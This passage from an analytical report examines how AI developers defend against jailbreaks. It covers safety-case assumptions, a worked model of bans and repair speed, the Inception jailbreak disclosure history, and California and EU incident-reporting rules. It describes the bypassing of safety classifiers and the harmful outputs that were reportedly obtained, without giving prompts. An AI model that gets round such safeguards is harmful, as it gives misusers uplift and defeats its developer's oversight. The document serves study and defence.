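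The argument is much weaker for harms that need only a few requests, because the damage could occur before any repair. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Their model also excludes skilled, well-funded groups like the state-sponsored hackers in Anthropic's investigations.

Another assumption is that the safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this by pointing out that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. But the developer can also leave them off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than in a public product. Attacking the classifiers would never have revealed this problem, so Anthropic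 needed to check that they were running on all the traffic they were supposed to cover.

The case by Clymer and colleagues follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025), which set out five steps for a developer:

1. State which attackers and harms the safeguards have to stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
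5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The fourth step accounts for the larger number of people who attack a model once it is public. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They would pay red-teamers well for success and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. The developer would also avoid training on the red team's attempts, except through its normal repairs, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only these testers.

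### An estimate of who gets through

A simpler invented example makes it easier to see how bans and repairs affect the result. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 10% of them find a bypass, and the developer bans 80% of those before they finish:

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 20

Twenty of the 1,000 people get what they wanted if the bypass stays open. If everyone starts on the day the bypass appears, and the lengths of their projects are spread evenly between zero and 60 days, a repair on day 15 would come too late to stop a quarter of the projects, and a repair on day 30 too late to stop half. The table shows how many people finish, assuming that the developer is equally likely to ban people with short and long projects.

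| Ban rate | Repair after 3 days | Repair after 15 days | Repair after 30 days | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

Repair time matters more than the ban rate over these ranges. Repairing in three days rather than never cuts the number who finish by a factor of 20, while raising the ban rate from 60% to 95% cuts it by a factor of eight.

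However, the table's figures hold only if each repair stops the whole class of attack. With an 80% ban rate and a three-day repair, one person finishes and the repair stops another 19. If half of those 19 find a variation that still works, about ten people finish in total, as many as with a complete repair after 30 days. Blocking one prompt within three days may therefore stop no more people than blocking the whole technique after a month.

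Fast repair also loses its value if the project is short. If everyone needed only one day, all 20 would finish before a three-day repair was complete. The developer would then have to ban people sooner or make the bypass harder to find.

The ban rate is probably the least certain of these inputs, because a developer can count the accounts it bans but not the misusers it never notices. A developer that banned 80 people would have the same ban records whether it missed 20 others, for a ban rate of 80%, or 320, for a rate of 20%. Banned people can also return. In the 80% case, if half of them opened a new account after each ban and faced the same chance of being banned again, the number who eventually finished would rise from 20 to about 33.

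A developer could estimate the share of misusing accounts it bans by running test accounts that imitate misuse. If it banned 40 of 50 such accounts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 89%, so between 11 and 33 of the 100 people with a bypass would avoid a ban. That range would be too optimistic if the test accounts were less careful than real criminals.

The number of people who will try to misuse a model is even harder to estimate, but it cancels out when a developer compares two sets of safeguards against the same attackers.

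### How quickly developers repair

The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic took up to 18 days to repair the bypass that Amazon reported, counting from the government's directive on June 12, 2026 to the announcement of the new classifier on June 30. Fable 5 was offline during that time, so attackers could not use the bypass on it, though users also lost access.

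An 18-day repair could be too slow if the model stayed online during the repair. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 may have hit 17 organisations in a month. At that pace, an attacker could hit about ten in 18 days.

Broader changes to a classifier can take longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, with feedback from internal and external experts. A developer that wanted to cover a new class of attack might also have to rewrite the rules and check what else the classifier then blocked.

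Anthropic has promised to respond faster to the worst jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid or banking system. It will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms how severe the jailbreak is. In June 2026 it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It told the US government that it would report significant jailbreaks promptly and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them.

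Round-the-clock intake mainly reduces the delay before someone reads a report. The company still has to reproduce the jailbreak, train a repair and check how many harmless requests the repair blocks.

OpenAI has paid for jailbreaks through bounties, including its 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that its regression tests on GPT-6 Astra covered jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. Such tests matter because a developer that replaces its model every few months could reintroduce a weakness it had already repaired.

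Developers and governments have not agreed on how quickly jailbreaks should be fixed. A fixed deadline would have made the US government's demands over Fable 5 in June more predictable, but a deadline short enough for a dangerous jailbreak would force hasty, overly broad fixes for minor ones.

### Reports from outside researchers

Repair can't begin until the developer learns of the bypass, and outside researchers often find it first. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that the reporting of flaws in AI systems lags far behind practice in software security. They recommend a standard report form, and disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also recommend shared infrastructure for sending a report to every company affected by the flaw.

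Legal protection matters to researchers because attacking a safeguard without permission can break a developer's terms of use. They could face a legal claim or lose their accounts, and better monitoring makes losing an account more likely. A developer could exempt registered researchers from bans, but would then have to make sure that criminals didn't register too.

A jailbreak called Inception shows how reporting can go wrong. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, published a record of it in April 2025, titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The record credits the discovery to the researcher David Kuszmar and lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The centre had notified Anthropic on March 6 but had received no statement from the company when it last updated the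 record on April 29.

Kuszmar wrote about his jailbreaks again in July 2026, arguing in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) that they expose an industry-wide problem and that companies should slow deployment. A complaint about Anthropic followed in December, apparently also from Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the researcher, the company had marked the jailbreaks as "resolved", but Inception still worked on Claude with exactly the same prompts a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing. The researcher also complained that the company did not answer reports about it.

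*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) includes a photograph of the listing ceremony dated November 19, 2026. The retest therefore took place about 20 months after the CERT centre first notified Anthropic, although some press coverage could make the problem seem only a few months old.

If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic failed at basic follow-up, because rerunning a few known prompts takes minutes. It may have repaired the models it offered at the time and the weakness returned in a later one, or it may have closed the report without a working repair. Anthropic could find out which happened by running the same prompts on every Claude model it still has.

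The complaint is weaker evidence of danger. It rests on one person's tests, and the CERT Coordination Center considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, though it thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. The answers Kuszmar obtained from various models reportedly covered firebombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. Recipes for the first two are easy to find elsewhere, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether the enrichment advice was correct or gave any uplift.

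The CERT record also shows why Longpre and colleagues want better coordination. The centre notified Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 50 days before publication, but X only 17 days before. DeepSeek replied that it regarded the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The record marks DeepSeek as unaffected by Inception, though its summary lists the company among those affected.

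A researcher with a similar finding today might still struggle to work out where to report it. Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so it is unclear whether it would accept a report that another Claude model had produced drug recipes.

### What developers must report by law

The incident-reporting rules in California and the EU don't cover a bypass merely because it works. Both depend mainly on the harm that follows.

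California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The most likely way for a user's bypass to qualify is by causing harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have played one of several listed roles, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that people closely directed might therefore fall outside the definition,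 however much damage it caused.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This resembles the uplift test in Anthropic's severity scale, but a developer can't avoid the duty by showing that a competitor's jailbroken model gives the same answer.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

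- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The table applies these definitions to some hypothetical cases. The answers are interpretations, since the details of a real case could change them.

| Case | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
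| A researcher finds a universal jailbreak and nobody uses it for harm | No | Not as a serious incident |
| A criminal uses a bypass to steal 140,000 people's political opinions | Probably not | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| A bypass helps someone kill one person | Probably not | Yes |
| A bypass gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |

A universal jailbreak could still have legal consequences in the EU before it causes harm. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agreed to update their safety reports to the AI Office if new evidence materially undermines their argument that a model's risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak that the company could not repair might undermine that argument, but a narrow one probably would not.

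Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have triggered either incident-reporting duty, because nobody has linked it to any harm.
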